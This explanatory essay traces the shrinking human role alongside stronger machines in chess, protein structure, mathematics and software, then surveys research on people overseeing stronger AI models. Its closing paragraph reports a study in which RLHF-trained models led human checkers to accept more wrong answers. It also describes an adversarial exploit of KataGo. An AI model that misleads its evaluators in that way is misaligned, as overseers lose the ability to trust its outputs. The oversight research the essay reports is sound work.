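Most of the successful hybrids used machines that were about as good as the people, or that did a different job. When the AI is clearly stronger, people working with it do worse on average than it does alone. But each experiment tested one machine at one time, so they can't show how the human contribution changes as the machine improves. Chess, protein structure, mathematics and software are better evidence of this, because the human share of the work has changed in each field and there is a record of the change.

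### Chess

Chess suits the question because games have clear results and people using engines (chess programs) can play against engines alone. In 1997 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. A year later he played six games against Veselin Topalov in which each of them could consult a PC, and they drew 3–3. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, recalls that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, and he thinks the computers canceled his advantage at calculating tactics.

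In June 2005 the website Playchess ended its first big "freestyle" tournament, which any combination of people and computers could enter. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that the winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two American amateurs rated 1685 and 1398. Some of the grandmasters they faced were rated 1,000 points higher. Cramton and Stephen used three ordinary computers and four chess engines, and they won the final 2.5 to 1.5 against a grandmaster who had a strong colleague and computers of his own. Some people suspected Kasparov of secretly helping them, which he denied.

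Kasparov concluded that "weak human + machine + better process" had beaten a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, a strong human with a machine and a worse process. The tournament is decent evidence that people could still improve on engines in 2005. Teams with people dominated engines playing alone, and even Hydra, a chess supercomputer, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. The claim about process rests mostly on one team, which won a four-game final by a single point. Ten months later, a team that relied on Hydra won the second tournament, according to ChessBase's *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament* (2006).

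In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan used a stronger engine from 2013 to grade the moves in all eight tournaments of this series, which ran until 2008, and in engine-only events from the same years. When he ranked performances by how often the players chose the same move as the grading engine, teams with people took 42 of the top 50 places. When he ranked them by the average size of their errors, the teams did slightly worse than the engines. Many of the best engine results came from matches with more thinking time, so this comparison may understate what people added.

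By 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen suspected that the human contribution was running out. In *What are humans still good for?* (2013), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, he listed four ways in which a person could help:

- steer the engine's search away from unpromising moves
- notice where engines disagree, and have them look harder there
- decide when to spend more time on a move
- prepare a trap for an opponent whose engine uses a known library of openings

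Cowen expected better engines to make most of these harder to exploit, but thought noticing disagreements might stay useful longer. Players he cited believed that people no longer helped in 90-minute games, where their attempts to help might be "noise", but still helped when they had a day for each move.

The Freestyle Battle 2014 tested the 90-minute case, with 30 entrants and a few extra seconds for each move. Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, gives the results after 18 of the 29 rounds, including 96 games between teams with people (which players call centaurs) and engines alone:

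| Engine playing alone | Teams won | Drawn | Teams lost | Teams' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 14 | 26 | 8 | 56% |
| Houdini | 5 | 8 | 0 | 69% |
| Komodo | 1 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| A private engine from Abu Dhabi | 4 | 22 | 4 | 50% |
| All | 24 | 59 | 13 | 56% |

This is a small lead. If the two sides were equally strong, luck alone would produce a gap in wins at least this large about one time in ten. The teams also moved first, as White, in 54 of the 96 games. That doesn't explain the whole lead, because the teams scored 65 percent with White and the engines only 56 percent. But the private engine, which ran on very powerful hardware, held the teams to an even score, so a faster computer may have helped about as much as a person did. Nickel notes that the teams also needed more time to operate their engines and sometimes made mistakes in doing so.

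By 2017 it was hard to find a lead for human-machine teams over engines playing alone. After a tournament with $20,000 in prizes, players went through the decisive games in a forum thread, *$20,000 ICUC* (Anderson, Cumnor and Ozymandias). Thomas Zipproth, who maintains a library of openings for engines, wrote that most wins came from errors in such libraries or against a few weak entrants. He warned that mouse slips and lost connections would now dominate the results unless players avoided them. Another contributor still thought that people helped but called the gap between the best teams and the best engines negligible. Accounts differ on whether a team or an engine finished first.

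Humans kept adding something for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines. Edwards (2023), who had just won the 32nd world championship, describes how this changed in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. In one of his older games, the engines of the time favored a line that won a pawn but led to an ending nobody could win. Edwards won with a different move he had prepared, whose benefits lay too far ahead for the engines to find. In 2017 he beat the reigning Russian champion with another prepared idea. Engines built on neural networks then made such ideas much rarer. In a game from the 2020 world final, Edwards needed 37 moves to make his opponent advance one pawn, and still only drew. He took the title with two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error, whereas Hans Berliner, the fifth champion, had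 finished with 12 more wins than losses.

Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, reports that about 98 percent of games in many correspondence tournaments are now draws. Engines that work on different principles still disagree, and Cowen thought people might keep the job of choosing between them. Software now does that job too, and Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) describes one such program.

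People therefore seem to have stopped making a measurable difference between about 2014 and 2017 at 90 minutes a game, and by the early 2020s in correspondence chess. The second date is less certain because perfect play by both sides probably ends in a draw, so a team with a slightly better idea may still be unable to win. The 98 percent also comes from games between people who all use engines, so it doesn't show how they would do against an engine alone.

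### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, and for decades nobody could reliably predict the shape from the order of those molecules. In 2008, researchers at the University of Washington released Foldit, an online game in which players pull and twist a model of a protein. A program called Rosetta scores each shape by its calculated stability. Rosetta also makes small adjustments automatically, so players mostly decide on the larger changes.

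*Predicting protein structures with a multiplayer online game* (Cooper et al., 2010) compared players with Rosetta's automatic method on ten proteins whose structures were not yet public. The players' models were better on five, about as good on three and worse on two. Players were especially good at puzzles that required large rearrangements, where they had to accept a lower score for a while to reach a higher one.

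In 2011 Foldit players helped determine the structure of an enzyme from a virus that causes an AIDS-like disease in monkeys, a problem scientists had failed to solve for more than a decade. Researchers had X-ray measurements of the enzyme but needed a roughly correct model to interpret them. Firas Khatib and colleagues gave the puzzle to the players, who produced a good enough model within three weeks. The same year, Khatib and colleagues showed that players were also turning some of their knowledge into software by saving their methods as small shareable programs. One of these programs was very similar to a method that scientists were developing separately.

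AlphaFold, a neural network from DeepMind, removed most of the need for Foldit players' predictions. In the 2020 round of CASP, a contest to predict unpublished protein structures, it scored a median of about 92 out of 100, close to the accuracy of experiments. Andrei Lupas, a biologist who assessed the results, said AlphaFold's model let his group solve in half an hour a structure it had worked on for ten years. Foldit players had given researchers similar help with another structure in 2011.

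Experts could still improve on AlphaFold for a while, much as the amateurs of 2005 had improved on their chess engines. In the 2022 contest, several groups beat its standard version, largely by giving it better data about related proteins and having it generate many more models. They improved how the network ran rather than folding the proteins themselves.

Foldit's players had already begun to move from predicting protein shapes to designing new proteins. Brian Koepnick and colleagues (2019) made 146 player-designed proteins in the laboratory, and 56 of them folded into stable shapes, including one with a fold never seen in nature. After AlphaFold became available, Foldit's developers added it to the game so that players could check whether their designs were likely to fold as intended. Players who in 2010 had searched for shapes that software scored were now proposing proteins and using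 software to predict the shapes. Software may take over design too, because programs such as RFdiffusion have generated working protein designs without any players since about 2023.

### Mathematics

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that Alpöge had worked with Claude and had also proved a broader version.

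People chose the problem long before Claude existed, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for a solution. The search was a joint effort at first, but *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". That suggests he contributed earlier, though it doesn't establish how much.

Software did most of the checking. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check that each step follows from the ones before. Reading it at one line a second, without stopping, would take a person more than six months. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians ran several different proof-checkers the next day and found every step valid. They had the same reason to use several checkers as reCAPTCHA had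 to ask several people, since a bug in one checker is unlikely to appear in the others.

People still had to confirm that the theorem in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis. Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that a computer can't settle this by checking the steps, since a flawless proof of a slightly different statement would also pass. The statement is short, so the part that needed human judgment was tiny compared with the part that didn't. Checking a proof doesn't require understanding it. As a hobby, McBurnett downloaded the Lean proofs that OpenAI had released earlier in the year and confirmed that they were internally consistent, without understanding any of them.

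Nobody has explained the proof yet. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who promotes Lean, said that for now "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Terence Tao, a Fields medalist, argued a few months earlier that mathematicians should focus less on being first to prove something and more on digesting proofs, which includes writing them up well and finding the "right" proof instead of the first one.

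The human share of the search looks smaller still for two other proofs from the same autumn. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), OpenAI released a proof by its models of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. The models found the proof on October 18, and a Lean version followed a day later. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes how Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs on November 23 of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about which formulas computers can evaluate efficiently. The two companies reached that result largely independently and published within a day of each other, which makes it less likely that either proof depended on one person's rare insight.

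People supplied the questions. Christopher Sogge posed the local smoothing conjecture in 1991, and Leslie Valiant defined VP and VNP in the late 1970s. Mathematicians also built most of the library of definitions that Lean proofs depend on.

### Software

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how he converted Bun, a program he created to run JavaScript code, to the programming language Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. The original had about 535,000 lines. Reading it at one line a second would have taken the engineer about 13.5 hours a day for all 11 days, so close reading can't have been the main safeguard. Rewriting an existing program suits this arrangement unusually well, because the old version shows what the new one should do and engineers can run the same tests on both. Sumner is not a neutral witness, since Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought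 Bun in 2025.

Figures from two AI companies suggest that ordinary development still involves people much more. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26 percent of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Google DeepMind reported in October that about 88 percent of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

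These figures conflict less than they first appear to. At both companies AI writes most of the code, but someone still has to decide whether a change is worth making and whether it did what they wanted. The companies count different things, so we can't tell from the 26 percent and the 88 percent which has automated more. Anthropic's figure rose so quickly in six months that any estimate of the human share will soon be out of date.

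### When help becomes noise

Cowen's worry about chess applies more widely. He thinks a person may add real value for years, in reading medical scans for example, and then quite suddenly add none. Comparing the machine errors a person fixes with the errors they introduce shows why this can happen.

As in the clinical studies, overrides help only if they fix more errors than they introduce. If the machine is wrong on a share m of cases, and the person fixes a share c of its wrong answers and spoils a share f of its right ones, that means

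c × m > f × (1 − m)

If the person fixes half of the machine's errors, the share of right answers they can afford to spoil shrinks rapidly as the machine improves:

| Machine's accuracy | Right answers the person can afford to spoil |
|---|---|
| 80% | fewer than 1 in 8 |
| 95% | fewer than 1 in 38 |
| 99% | fewer than 1 in 198 |
| 99.9% | fewer than 1 in 1,998 |

A careful person might spoil one right answer in 50 through tiredness or a plausible but mistaken idea. This person is a great help to a machine that is right 80 percent of the time but makes the results worse when the machine is right 99 percent of the time. The table also probably overstates the person's contribution, because the errors that remain in a better machine are probably harder to spot, which would lower c as well.

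Chess follows this pattern closely. The mouse slips that worried Zipproth had always happened, but they began to matter once the engines left people little to correct. Protein structure prediction looks similar, since few people could now improve one of AlphaFold's more confident models by adjusting it by hand.

The argument about noise fits mathematics and software less well. Nobody improved the Riemann proof by overruling Claude on individual steps, and if someone had introduced an invalid step, Lean would have rejected it. Where a reliable check exists, f can be close to zero and a person can try things without doing harm. Tests provide a less complete check for software, because a program can pass every test and still do something nobody wanted. The argument therefore applies strongly to a person who overrides answers one at a time, but much less to one who sets the task or decides what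 counts as success.

### What people might still supply

People who expect a lasting human role usually give several reasons, and the four fields support them to different degrees.

One way people can still add something is by knowing things the machine doesn't. An engineer may know that a customer depends on an odd feature, or that the company plans to drop a product. People never had this advantage in chess, which Kasparov calls a "100 percent information game", and had almost none in predicting a protein's shape from its sequence. Where the advantage exists, it lasts only until somebody writes the information down where the machine can use it, though the experiment with medical chatbots showed that people are often bad at passing on what they know.

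The claim that people decide what is wanted holds up better. Even in chess, where the rules fix the goal, people have responded to the draws by changing the goal. Nickel's correspondence tournament is testing a scoring system by the Slovenian physicist Venceslav Rutar, in which a player who draws with extra material gets three points and the opponent gets one. Foldit's players moved from finding a protein's shape to choosing which protein to make. Mathematicians posed the conjectures and now have to decide how much a proof is worth if nobody understands it. People can make these choices without being better than the machine at the task. But the work doesn't require many people, and the rise in Anthropic's figure suggests that a machine could make many of the smaller choices for them.

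Responsibility would justify keeping a person even if that person never improved a result, because someone has to answer for a wrong diagnosis or a faulty release. But a supervisor with no good tests and no time to read the code takes the blame without reducing the risk. People kept on to take responsibility therefore also need a way to check the work.

The remaining reason is that people can catch mistakes that a machine shares with its copies. Running the same engine twice doesn't protect against its blind spots. In one game from the 2014 tournament, though, Erdogan Günes trusted the engines and missed a mistake they shared. He had a winning move but chose another because several engines rated the position as a draw either way. The win depended on sacrificing a rook for a benefit that came about ten moves later, and in Nickel's later tests, Houdini needed more than an hour to find any advantage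 in the move. A different engine, Komodo, exposed the mistake while running on Günes's opponent's computer.

Go offers a better case that people still add something. In 2022, Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, which plays far better than any human. Their program learned to beat KataGo in more than 97 percent of games with an odd strategy that loses to ordinary amateurs. KataGo would let a large group of its own stones be surrounded, apparently without detecting the danger. Although it took software to find this flaw, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned to exploit it and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo in 2023 without a computer's help. The same strategy worked against other leading Go programs, so those programs would have been poor checks on one another.

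### Checking a stronger model's work

People and software found the Go weakness together, so it seems natural to give a human checker a machine as well. Several groups have tested this with language models, usually by having people judge an answer with help from a different model or another copy of the one that wrote it.

At OpenAI, William Saunders and colleagues (2022) trained a model to point out flaws in summaries. People who saw its criticisms found about 50 percent more flaws than people who worked without them. The model augmented people's work, but this result doesn't establish whether the people were still needed.

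In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 to criticize code that ChatGPT had written. They compared its reviews with those of paid human reviewers and of reviewers who used the model. The model caught more bugs than the people did. The pairs caught about as many as the model alone, but reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. Whether the pairs did better than the model therefore depends on how much false alarms matter. Removing them helps a programmer who has to investigate every report, though it is a more modest contribution than finding the bugs.

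In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic had people answer difficult multiple-choice questions while chatting with a language model they knew was unreliable. These people did substantially better than either the model alone or people working without it. However, the model was far weaker than current ones, and people could catch many of its errors by questioning it or noticing contradictions.

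In a more recent Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity: A Goal for Amplified Oversight* (2025), people and an AI system checked whether factual claims were true. Using the AI's rating when the AI was confident and a person's rating when it was not gave better results than either alone. An AI assistant improved people's accuracy further, but they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only the evidence it had found.

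That difference fits what happened in mathematics. A person can add something by looking at evidence, or by confirming that a formal statement has the right meaning, without being as good as the machine at the whole task. Judging the machine's own account of its answer is harder, and ordinary training can make it harder still. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues compared models before and after training that rewards answers people approve of. After the training, the models were not much better at the tasks, but people with a few minutes to check an answer accepted wrong ones more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about a text and 18 points on programming problems.
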